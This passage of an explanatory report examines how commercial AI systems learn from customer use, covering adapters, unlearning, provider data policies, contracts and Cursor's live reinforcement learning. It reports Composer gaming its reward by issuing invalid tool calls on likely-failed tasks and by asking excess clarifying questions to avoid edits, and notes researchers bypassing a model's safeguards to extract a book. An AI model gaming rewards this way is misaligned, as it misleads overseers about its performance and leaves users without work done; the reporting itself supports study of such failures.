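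The major developers offer pinning mainly to customers who connect to a model through their own software. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic sold access to versions with a date in the name, and Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. People using a chatbot app had less control. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. After complaints, it restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days of the removal.

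Notice helps only if it reaches the people who rely on the system. Eglovitch reports that among the medical devices whose plans described how users would hear about changes, 70% used the label or instructions, 33% an on-screen message and 30% direct correspondence, with some using more than one method. A doctor who has used a device for a year may have little reason to reread its instructions. The FDA asks developers to consider whether users can read the new label before an update and decline the update, and whether there will be criteria for rolling it back. It also asks whether the developer will run earlier patients' data through the new version and tell them if the result would have been meaningfully different.

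Pinning has the same drawbacks as any frozen model, and it doesn't last. The developer has to pay to keep old versions running, so it eventually retires them. The bank must then accept a newer version, find another supplier or run a model on its own machines.

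## The case for letting each customer decide

Under this position, each customer decides whether the system learns from its operational data, and anything learned stays in that customer's own memory, documents or adapter. One bank could let its assistant learn that a new card is free after a theft, another could teach its assistant to charge £10, and a third could switch learning off. The developer's shared model would stay the same for all of them, so no bank would receive a rule learned from a competitor's clerks.

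Supporters first argue that the bank owns the corrections, which come from its staff and describe its business. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* assures organisations that their data is "entirely owned by you". The bank also knows its own policies and has to face the account holder when a reply is wrong. But its right to choose has limits even inside the bank, because a message about a stolen card contains personal details of the account holder, who has legal rights over them and usually hasn't agreed to anything about AI.

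### How an adapter keeps one customer's changes separate

A language model consists mostly of matrices, large tables of numbers by which it multiplies the numbers that represent a text. In 2021 Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which has become the usual way to build an adapter. Take one matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning may change all of them. LoRA leaves W alone and trains two thin matrices instead: A, with 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and B, with 4,096 rows and 8 columns. If x is the list of 4,096 numbers coming in, the model now computes

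Wx + BAx

Matrix A reduces x to eight numbers, matrix B expands them back to 4,096, and the model adds the result to W's output. A and B hold 32,768 numbers each, so the adapter for this matrix has 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many as W. A full adapter repeats this for many of the model's matrices.

The number eight is the adapter's rank, which limits how varied the changes can be. A rank of eight may be enough to teach the model a bank's tone of voice or its habit of checking the card type first, but too low to teach it a large body of new knowledge. Dan Biderman and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained on programming and mathematics with low-rank adapters generally learned less than fully fine-tuned models, but also lost less of their other abilities.

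Removing an adapter restores the shared model because training never changed W. Without the BA term, the model computes Wx, as it did before. Operators who add BA into W in advance to save computation need to keep a clean copy of W. One machine can also serve many customers by holding a single copy of W and computing Wx + B₁A₁x for the first bank's requests and Wx + B₂A₂x for the second's. The first bank's training cannot alter B₂ or A₂.

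The separation still depends on ordinary software. If the server loads the wrong adapter, or the search runs over the wrong bank's documents, one customer's information can reach another. An adapter also doesn't separate people inside the bank. An administrator can hide a folder of private-banking letters from most clerks, but if the adapter was trained on those letters, any clerk who uses it might get the model to reveal parts of them. To prevent this, the bank would have to train a separate adapter for each team.

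An adapter is also tied to the model it was made for. Training adjusted B and A to correct the errors of this particular W. If the developer releases a new model with different matrices, the old adapter may not fit at all, and the bank has to train another. Notes and documents don't have this problem, because any model can read them.

### Why shared weights are hard to clean

Suppose the developer had put the bank's corrections into the shared model, and the bank then changed its mind. Training proceeds in small steps, each of which starts from the weights that the last step produced:

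wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η g(wₜ, dₜ)

Here wₜ stands for the weights at step t and dₜ for the batch of data used at that step. The gradient g gives the direction in which the error on that batch rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. If batch 500 contained the bank's corrections, the developer could in principle record the change made at step 500 and subtract it at the end. But step 501 and every later step started from weights that the bank's data had already altered, so the subtraction would not produce the model the developer would have had without the bank.

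The sure way to remove the bank's data from the model is to go back to a copy saved before batch 500 and train again without that data. Atlassian, which makes the workplace tools Jira and Confluence, has promised something similar. It will retrain models that used a customer's data if the customer opts out, according to The Stack's *Atlassian to train AI on data from all but its top-paying users* (2026). Retraining a large language model whenever a customer leaves could be very expensive, but retraining an adapter is cheap by comparison. If an account holder asks the bank to erase a conversation, the bank can drop it from a small training set and train the adapter again.

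Developers have good reason to worry about what shared weights retain. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It sometimes stopped after a while and produced text from its training data instead. The researchers collected more than 10,000 distinct passages word for word with about $200 of queries. In January 2026 Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues reported extracting long stretches of books from commercial models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel after they bypassed its safeguards, while GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4% of the book.

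Harry Potter is close to a worst case, because copies and quotations of it are all over the internet. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found in 2022 that models generated a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. A model is therefore unlikely to repeat a clerk's one-off correction word for word. It is more likely to repeat a standard letter that clerks paste into the assistant every day, unless the developer removes the duplicates. It can also learn the bank's fee rule without memorising any sentence that contained it.

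Researchers have looked for ways to remove data with less computation, an approach called unlearning. A typical method trains the model a little further so that it stops giving the unwanted answers but keeps its other abilities. In 2024, Pratyush Maini and colleagues tested such methods by inventing 200 authors, teaching models facts about them, and then trying to make the models forget some of the authors. None of the methods they tried produced a model that behaved as if it had never seen the facts.

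Other experiments suggest that such methods often hide knowledge instead of removing it. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that models kept about 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose when the methods used also tried to preserve the models' usefulness. The figure rose to 83% when the weights were stored less precisely, a routine way to make a model cheaper to run. Jakub Łucki and colleagues recovered most of a model's supposedly deleted hazardous knowledge by fine-tuning it on ten unrelated examples. These experiments date from 2024 and used open models much smaller than today's best, so the percentages may not carry over. Even so, a customer has good reason to ask what a supplier means by deletion.

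A developer can also limit each record's influence before training starts. Differential privacy requires that, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible resulting models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

where M is the training procedure and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. Google released a small model called VaultGemma in September 2025 with ε = 2. Leaving δ aside, no outcome could be more than e², or about 7.4, times as likely with a given record as without it. Google put the model's abilities roughly level with those of unprotected models from five years earlier, which is a steep price.

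For VaultGemma, a record is one stretch of text, and a bank contributes thousands of them. The guarantee weakens exponentially as the number of records grows, and for ten records the factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million. So this protection might hide one clerk's correction without hiding what the bank as a whole had taught the model.

### What providers may train on

In most services, the type of account determines whether the provider trains on what people type. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that the company trains on individuals' data unless they opt out, but on organisations' data only if they opt in. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* says that opting out applies only to new conversations.

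Anthropic moved its personal accounts to a similar arrangement in 2025. It had trained on chats only when users switched a setting on. Now it trains on them unless users switch it off (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents this as giving users a choice, and existing users had to make one to keep using Claude after October 8, 2025. The new terms cover new chats and any old chat that a user resumes. Anthropic keeps these chats for five years if the user allows training, and otherwise applies its earlier 30-day period. The five-year rule also covers feedback on Claude's replies.

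Users can still delete a chat. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says the company will remove deleted chats from its storage systems within 30 days and will not use them in future training. But deleting a chat cannot remove it from a model that has already learned from it.

In 2025, Google and Microsoft both set different training rules for personal and business users. Google used personal Gemini chats to improve its models unless the user turned off an activity setting. It deleted chats after 18 months by default, but could keep them for up to three years if human reviewers had read them. Microsoft trained on personal Copilot conversations in many countries unless the user objected. Both companies promised business customers of their office software that they would not train general models on those customers' content without permission.

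Coding tools followed in March 2026, when Microsoft's GitHub, which stores much of the world's software, announced that it would start training on data from individual users of its assistant, Copilot, on April 24. The data includes the suggestions that programmers accept or change, the code around the cursor, file names and ratings. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) excludes the stored contents of private repositories, which are collections of code that outsiders can't see, but the snippets that Copilot processes when someone uses it inside a private repository may be used for training.

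| Service | Accounts | Training on customers' data | What the customer can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Free, Plus, Pro | On by default | Opt out, for new conversations |
| ChatGPT Business and Enterprise, API | Organisations | Off by default | Opt in |
| Claude | Free, Pro, Max | On unless the user switches it off | Change the setting at any time |
| GitHub Copilot | Free, Pro, Pro+ | On by default | Opt out |
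| GitHub Copilot | Business, Enterprise | Not covered by the 2026 change | No action needed |
| Jira and Confluence, in-app content | Free, Standard | On by default | An administrator can opt out |
| Jira and Confluence, metadata | Free, Standard, Premium | On | No opt-out |

Atlassian's rows are an exception to the pattern because its customers are mostly organisations. Atlassian's *Data contribution FAQs* (2026) dates its new terms to August 17, 2026. The terms distinguish in-app content, such as the text of a Confluence page, from metadata, meaning de-identified signals about how teams work. UC Today's *Atlassian Ties AI Data Collection Controls to Subscription Tier* quotes the company's assurance that every customer can opt out of contributing content. However, UC Today lists no opt-out for metadata on the Free, Standard and Premium plans, and ITdaily's *Atlassian to use customer data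 for AI training* (2026) confirms that only companies on the top plan can change that setting. Customers had 90 days to adjust the settings they controlled.

A bank can also lose control of its data without signing anything. If a clerk pastes an account holder's message into a personal ChatGPT or Claude account, the terms for individuals apply instead of the bank's contract. In response to GitHub's change, Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* (2026) bars the use of personal Copilot plans on institutional code unless the user has turned training off and obtained written approval in advance.

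### Fewer ways to fine-tune a commercial model

Customers can act on their choice only if someone sells them a way to do so, and OpenAI, one of the main suppliers, is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. It closed the service to organisations new to it on May 7, 2026, and on July 2 to those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027.

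Existing fine-tuned models will work only until OpenAI retires their base models. GPT-4.1 is due to shut down on January 14, 2027, along with every version that customers have tuned from it. A bank that tuned GPT-4.1 in the first days of January could use the result for little more than a week. OpenAI announced the shutdown three months ahead, although it says it gives at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. Some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown by paying for dedicated capacity.

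By contrast, Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, told existing customers in February that they could keep training two of them, gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). Hundreds of customers had used fine-tuned versions of these models. Both are now well behind the leading models, so a bank that stays may have to choose between a model it can train and a better one that it can't.

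Open-weight models, which anyone can download, avoid the problem. The bank can keep the weights and the adapter for as long as it likes, on its own machines or a rented service. In October 2025, Thinking Machines Lab launched a service that trains adapters for open models and lets customers take them away. If the bank switched to an open model, it would have to do the maintenance and safety testing that it used to leave to the developer. Banks that stay with OpenAI are left mostly with text (instructions, memory and documents). They may lose less than it first appears, because most of the gain in the experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues came from text.

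### Privacy law and orders to delete models

American and European regulators both restrict what a provider may do with data it already holds. In February 2024, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, issued nonbinding guidance warning companies against quietly rewriting their terms. They warned that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it starts using people's data to train AI and tells them only through a retroactive change to its privacy policy. Anthropic's pop-up window and GitHub's public notice a month ahead are more open than that, but people can still be left with a default they never notice.

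The FTC has also made companies destroy models. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, whose photo app had kept the pictures of people who closed their accounts. The company had to delete those pictures and the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. A 2022 settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, imposed a similar duty over children's data. Losing a shared model to such an order would do far more damage than losing an adapter. If a court found that one bank had handed over its account holders' messages unlawfully, deleting that bank's adapter would not affect other customers.

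The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects the people whom personal data describes. A supplier that processes such data for the bank must generally follow the bank's documented instructions. If the supplier trains its own product on account holders' messages, it is using them for its own purpose and needs its own legal basis. The bank also needs a lawful ground for passing the messages on, and ticking a box marked "help improve the model" doesn't supply one.

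In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted that a developer may sometimes rely on a "legitimate interest" instead of consent. The developer must show that it has such an interest, that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and that people's rights don't outweigh it. The Board also said that a trained model isn't automatically anonymous, because someone might extract personal data from it. Regulators can order a developer to erase a model in serious cases.

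In May 2025, Germany's Higher Regional Court of Cologne applied the test generously when it refused to stop Meta from training AI on posts that adult users had chosen to make public on Facebook and Instagram. Those users had been able to object. A message to a bank about a stolen card is private, so a developer could expect to find its use harder to justify.

### What the US government asks of its suppliers

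Large buyers can write their own terms, and the US federal government is the largest. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set rules for federal agencies' AI contracts. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, the contracts must bar suppliers from training publicly or commercially available AI on non-public agency data or the system's outputs unless the agency expressly agrees. The rules exempt common products with AI inside. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) gives a word processor as an example, but adds that one that people use primarily for its AI would probably still be covered.

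The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many agencies, has been turning such rules into a standard contract clause. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), barred contractors from training or fine-tuning on government data. A second draft in June kept the ban but narrowed the clause to language models that process government data, according to the law firm PilieroMazza (2026).

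The final clause took effect on October 19. The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that it overrides conflicting terms of service, including those that users accept by clicking. So a supplier can't loosen its promises to an agency by changing its online terms. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that contractors must tell the government within seven days about a material change that makes the model notably more biased, less safe or less accurate. Unlike the OMB exemption, the clause expressly includes document and productivity tools with AI features. It applies to subcontractors only if they handle government data. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews had argued for this over the summer, writing that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

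GSA also defined "government usage context" as records that exist because an agency used the model and that reveal how the agency works. This addresses a weakness in the usual distinction between content and metadata. A sudden rise in requests from one office could show what it is working on, even if nobody outside reads them. De-identification and aggregation, which Atlassian promises for its metadata, reduce that risk but may not remove it. Few private customers have the bargaining power to get a definition like GSA's into a contract.

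### When a ban on "improvement" forbids too much

Companies that do negotiate often ask for a complete ban. ThoughtRiver's *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026), a guide from a company that sells contract-review software, includes a sample clause that forbids the supplier to use customer data to "train, fine-tune, or otherwise improve any AI model or system" without written consent. Suppose an integrator sees that the bank's clerks keep correcting the same fee, and adds the right fee to the assistant's instructions. Without written consent, the integrator has broken the contract by using customer data to improve an AI system, even though the model hasn't changed and the data hasn't left the bank's system.

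The lawyers Barbezieux and Cisse (2026) warn against this kind of drafting in *What should my contract say about AI?*, published by the law firm Linklaters. Customers usually want to keep their data out of the underlying model, since training on it could breach confidentiality and give the model's provider an undeserved benefit. In what they call a closed system, the supplier keeps the data in its own segregated environment and doesn't train the underlying model on it, but can still use it to refine prompts, extend a knowledge base or adjust a workflow. A ban on any "training or improvement" could prohibit all of these uses, and might even stop the supplier from using customer data in the AI system at all.

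Their distinction is useful, but a supplier may serve several banks from its closed environment. If the integrator adds one bank's correction to a knowledge base that all its clients share, clerks at another bank may start waiving a fee that their bank charges, even though the data never left the supplier and the model never changed.

ThoughtRiver's suggested compromise lets the supplier use aggregated, de-identified usage data to improve its service for all customers, and forbids training on prompts, outputs or other content. It is unclear whether this wording allows the supplier to use a clerk's correction to update that clerk's own assistant. A clause specifying what the bank's data may change would serve the bank better. It could allow changes to the bank's own instructions, memory and documents, require approval for an adapter, and prohibit any change that affects another customer. It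 would also need to state who keeps the adapter and the notes when the contract ends.

### Untested changes and lost improvements

Most customers are poorly equipped to check what they change. A developer may have thousands of test questions and a team that tries to break the model. A small bank may have one administrator who adds a rule, asks the assistant about stolen cards, sees the right answer and stops testing. Fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the data looks harmless, and few banks would think to test for that. OpenAI also set November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for its evaluation tools and directed customers to a separate product, Promptfoo.

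The developer can't easily do the testing instead. If 200 banks each have an adapter, a new shared model requires 200 new adapters, each of which must be tested on its bank's policies. The developer could run the same safety tests on every adapter and leave the policy questions to the banks. This would catch the failures that matter to every bank, such as leaking account details. Such tests are less useful for memory, which may change many times a day. The developer and the bank may also disagree about who is liable when a system they have both altered fails.

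Separation also keeps customers from benefiting from one another's experience. Suppose a fault appears in one draft in 10,000. A bank that produces 1,000 drafts a week will see it about once every ten weeks, and its clerks may never recognise a pattern. Across 200 such banks, the fault appears about 20 times a week. If the banks share nothing, each must find and fix the fault alone, and the smallest will take longest. In support of pooling, GitHub reports that programmers accepted more of Copilot's suggestions in several languages after it began training on interaction data from Microsoft's employees, though it published no figures. GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) raises the same worry about government contracts, where small suppliers that depend on customers' data may be unable to improve their products.

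Letting customers volunteer their data is the natural compromise, but each has little reason to do so. For example, sharing might cost a bank £1,000 in legal checks and give each of the 200 banks, itself included, an improvement worth £50. If all of them shared, each would spend £1,000 and receive improvements worth £10,000. But each bank gets only £50 from its own contribution, so it does better by keeping its data and letting the others share theirs.

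This may help explain why providers rely so heavily on defaults, which bring in data from everyone who doesn't object. Providers can also charge for the right to refuse. Atlassian, for example, gives full control only to customers on its most expensive plan. A small firm on a cheaper plan benefits from pooled data but can't choose whether to contribute its own metadata.

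## The case for learning continuously from use

Supporters of continuous learning want a system to keep improving for as long as people use it. They argue that it can learn things from real use that it couldn't learn from any simulation, and that it will keep repeating its mistakes if it can't learn during use.

The best-known statement of this position is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). David Silver was then a leading researcher at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton is a Turing Award winner and a founder of reinforcement learning. They predict that a new generation of agents will gain superhuman abilities "by learning predominantly from experience". In their view, systems trained on human writing are approaching the limits of what that writing can teach them. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* connects the essay to Sutton's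 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", in which he argued that machines that learn for themselves with a lot of computing power eventually beat machines built on human insight.

One of the essay's examples is a health assistant that follows one person's sleep, exercise and diet for months and adjusts its advice according to what works. Its reward, the number that training tries to increase, would come from consequences such as a lower resting heart rate rather than from an expert's opinion of the advice. A frozen model with good notes could do some of this, but Silver and Sutton want the agent itself to get better at giving advice.

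The essay's main success story is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves mathematical theorems. It started with about 100,000 proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. This is learning from experience, but it involved no customers, and DeepMind could do all of it before release. The essay is therefore a better argument for learning by trial and error than for learning from customers. A supporter of learning from customers also has to show that they provide something a developer can't reproduce.

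Sutton sees no need to separate training from use. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he objects to the phrase "continual learning" because, he says, "All learning is continual."

### How Cursor trains on live use

Cursor has published the fullest account of a commercial product that learns this way. It first did this with Tab, a model in its code editor that suggests the next change as a programmer types. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and programmers either accepted or ignored each suggestion it showed.

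Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

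0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward will stay quiet the rest of the time. The weights then change according to a rule that, in its simplest form, is

w_new = w + η × r × ∇ log p(a | x)

x is the code on the screen, a is the model's action, r is the reward and η sets the step size. The last term is the direction of weight change that makes that action more likely. A positive reward moves the weights in that direction, and a negative reward moves them the opposite way. One acceptance counts as much as three rejections, so the two balance when programmers accept one suggestion in four.

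The rule works only with actions that the current weights produced, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version to collect data for the next step. Each round took 1.5 to 2 hours. Frequent releases are therefore part of the method as well as a way to deliver improvements sooner.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If they had previously accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions, they would now see 790 and accept about 303. The number of useful suggestions would hardly change, but unwanted ones would fall from 700 to 487, which suggests that Tab mostly learned when not to make a suggestion.

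Composer, Cursor's second model to learn from use, is an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, give a practical reason for training it on live use. A developer can build a good imitation of a programmer's computer, but it is much harder to imitate the programmer, who gives vague instructions and changes their mind. Each round of training has five steps:

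1. Cursor puts a version of Composer into service and collects billions of tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, from people's sessions with it.
2. Software turns people's responses into rewards. Useful signs include whether they keep an edit and whether they send a dissatisfied message afterwards.
3. The training system calculates how to change the weights, and changes all of them, not just a small adapter.
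4. Cursor runs the new version through its tests to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, the new version replaces the old one.

A round takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. It compared versions of Composer 1.5 among users of Auto, a setting that lets the editor choose the model. The share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

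These gains are modest. If people sent a dissatisfied message after 200 of every 1,000 tasks, a 3.13% fall would reduce that to about 194. Cursor published neither the starting levels nor the margins of error. It also didn't compare live training with the same amount of extra training in simulation, so the results show that training on live use can improve a model, but not that simulation couldn't have produced the same gains.

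Composer also falls between two of the four positions. Its weights don't change from one reply to the next, and every version must pass tests, as supporters of tested releases want. But the updates follow automatically from use and happen several times a day, which leaves people little time to study each one. Pacchiardi and colleagues would probably count it as parameter-based learning.

### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

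Composer twice learned to score well without doing what Cursor wanted. The first problem involved tool calls, the commands an agent issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally threw away any example with an invalid tool call. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure. On a task with a 20% chance of success, an attempt with valid calls has an average reward of −0.6, but an attempt with an invalid call gets no score. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and giving them a negative reward.

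The second problem was that Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. This was harder to spot because asking is often right, as when a request is ambiguous. But part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not be penalised for code it didn't write, and nothing in the reward discouraged it from asking too many questions. Without a fix, it would have made fewer and fewer edits. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the rate of editing. An assistant at the bank could go wrong in the same way, since it could avoid quoting a wrong fee by always asking the customer another question instead of answering.

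Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more opportunities to game its reward, because the model could exploit any part of the system that collects and scores responses. But they argue that live training also makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real programmers want their work done and will complain if it isn't.

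That defence depends on people noticing the problem and on the reward reflecting what they want, and their approval is an imperfect guide to what they want. In the editing case, Cursor credits its own monitoring, rather than complaints, with catching the problem. Simulated training also produces such problems. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that started leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments and tended to use only the terminal, ignoring its other tools. In simulation, though, the developer can correct such habits before any customer encounters them.

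Cursor still relies heavily on simulation, which live use has supplemented but not replaced. It built Composer 2 by training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on more code and then on tasks in simulated Cursor sessions. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* reports 25 times as many synthetic tasks for the next model.

Live training also needs an enormous amount of use, because the signal is noisy and Cursor needs large batches to make progress. At 1,000 drafts a week, the bank in the earlier examples would take about 7,700 years to match one day of Tab's requests, and one clerk's correction would barely change the weights. This favours a model that many customers share, which conflicts with the wish to keep each customer's lessons separate. Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations, but probably only the largest produce enough data to train one this way.

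SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026. In its announcement, Cursor promised more capable models at lower cost but didn't mention training on live use, so it is unclear whether the five-hour cycle continues. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the product is now named Grok Build. A change of owner can also reopen questions about data. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports that engineers at Cursor discovered a potential problem shortly before SpaceX's AI unit launched a personal agent in August, though the investigation doesn't prove that any confidential data was misused.

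### What an unchanging model loses

A model that doesn't keep learning can also become less accurate over time, a problem called drift. In 2017 Sharon Davis and colleagues studied models that predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, in patients at US veterans' hospitals. They built seven models from one year of admissions and tested them on admissions over the next nine years. The models remained about as good at ranking patients from low to high risk, but they increasingly overestimated the risk. If doctors order extra tests for anyone whose predicted risk is above 10%, they will order unnecessary tests for more and more patients.

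The problem also occurs outside hospitals. In 2022 Daniel Vela and colleagues tested four standard kinds of model on data from healthcare operations, transport, finance and weather, and found that the models' quality declined over time in 91% of cases.

Such results show the harm in never updating a model, but they don't show that it must learn continuously. A hospital could correct the kidney models by rescaling their predictions to match recent patients, perhaps once a year. The Bosch maintenance study, in which continual learning beat the alternatives, is better evidence for continuous learning, because the machines often produced too much data to store and retrain on. The developer of a bank's assistant doesn't have this problem, since a year of letters about stolen cards takes up very little space.

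Factories can also respond to drift without learning all the time. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) describes a system that checks its models once a week at each plant. It retrains them if performance has fallen too far, if someone has replaced or serviced equipment, or if enough new data has accumulated. The system then tests several candidate models on past data and keeps only the best. The best design may change with the season. This series of automated, tested releases suits a process that changes over weeks rather than minutes.

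Updating too often also has drawbacks. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) starts from the principle that the benefit of each change must justify its drawbacks, and treats retraining as only one possible response to drift, alongside alerting a person and returning to an earlier version. One policy compared in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) retrains only when a measure of drift has stayed high for three periods in a row, so that a single unusual period doesn't trigger an update.

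That comparison also shows a limit on how fast any system can learn from outcomes, because the update doesn't go ahead until the correct answers arrive. A developer knows within hours whether a program ran or a flight was late, but may not know for years whether a scan showed the early signs of a disease. A medical model that changed its weights after every patient would mostly be learning from doctors' opinions at the time.

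### Whether memory and retrieval are enough

A sceptic can accept that systems should learn from use but see no reason to change the weights, since a system could write down what it learns and look it up when needed. In February 2026 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz predicted that skills (written instructions that an agent loads for particular kinds of task) and context would mostly solve continual learning. He added that developers replace their models every few months, so a customer whose model had learned in its weights would have to repeat that learning on the new model or stay one model behind. The same month, Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, reported that coding agents already looked through his earlier projects and applied lessons from them to new ones. He struggled to see how this differed from learning on the job.

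The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel took the opposite view in June 2025. He compared current models to a saxophone student who gets one attempt, makes a mistake and has to leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play the piece without ever having practised. Patel argued that nobody learns the saxophone that way, however good the notes are.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tests the disagreement by comparing eight ways for a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to learn from a sequence of tasks. Two methods store what the model learns as text. GEPA rewrites the model's instructions after reviewing its mistakes, and ACE keeps a playbook of advice. Four others train all the weights. Of these, SDFT teaches the model new material while keeping it close to its previous version, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, compares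 several answers to the same question and favours the better ones. The last two methods compress information into small or temporary changes to the weights, and they did little to help the model learn new tasks.

| What the model had to learn | Methods that store text | Methods that train the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Three unrelated subjects in turn: using tools, finance, biology | GEPA improved quickly at finance, then lost almost all the gain after biology | SDFT finished at or above its starting score in all three |
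| Facts that changed on Wikipedia over about two months | GEPA learned the most new facts, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 | GRPO gained 1.6 points on average without that loss; SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
| Whether a share price would rise after a company's annual report | Both methods got worse at predicting later years | SDFT reached about 62% on later years; GRPO got worse |
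| Three-step tasks in an imitation of Gmail | ACE raised success from 32.4% to 46.5% | Training on a stronger agent's successes raised a smaller model from 0% to 40% |

No method was best on every task. Staying close to the previous version helped SDFT keep old skills but hindered it when old facts had become false. GRPO did well on changed facts, where the reward was clear, but poorly on share prices, where much of the movement is noise. Text worked well on the Gmail tasks, which most resemble an assistant's daily work.

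None of the eight methods looks up documents in the ordinary way, so the results don't show that retrieval is inadequate. GEPA and ACE put everything they learn into one text, so an addition can crowd out or contradict something older. With separate documents, a bank can change the replacement fee from £10 to £12 on one page without touching the page on overdrafts. The model was also small and had its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and larger models may use written advice better.

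Robots provide a fairer test of Patel's argument, since handling objects is a physical skill. In *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026), three models learned 50 simulated tasks by trying them and keeping written notes. After 301 to 518 attempts in total, the models had passed the demonstration stage on 47 to 50 of the tasks. The system then froze the notes for later use. The models learned far more from notes than Patel's analogy would suggest, although, unlike his students, they also had many chances to practise. The process was also slow and expensive. A single later attempt with one of the models, GPT-6.1-Sol, took about 55 model calls and 2.33 million tokens.

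Notes are less useful when the system has few successes to record. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) studies an agent that converts databases from Oracle's software to PostgreSQL, a free alternative. Over seven rounds, the agent stored 311 memories, but its score for how closely its work matched the reference answers rose only from 0.141 to 0.155. Until the last round, the memory contained examples of what not to do but no verified successes. Training the model's weights on the same experience would probably have run into the same problem.

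All of this is consistent with the experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues, which suggested keeping facts as text and training some habits into the weights. Withholding a suggestion at the right time is one such habit for Tab, because it is hard to put into words when to do so.

### Models that edit their own weights

In Cursor's system, people design the reward and a separate training program calculates the changes. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, let a model change its own weights. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, access to those weights and its graded answers to practice math problems. It could write short programs to inspect and change the weights, and run itself up to 20 times to see what a change did. The researchers blocked the usual training methods, so the model had to work out every edit by reasoning.

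In one session, the model noticed that 80.5% of its answers ran out of space before it finished, although 96% of the finished ones were right. It compared its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally for each token, in answers that finished and answers that didn't. It then looked for a direction u that separated the two groups and edited a matrix W with the formula

W_new = W − αuuᵀW

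The term uuᵀW is the part of the matrix's output that lies along u, and α sets how much of it to remove. The model first tried editing the later layers, but this made its answers worse, so it dropped those edits. It then edited two matrices in an early layer, removing 5% of their output along such a direction. Accuracy on 490 unseen problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

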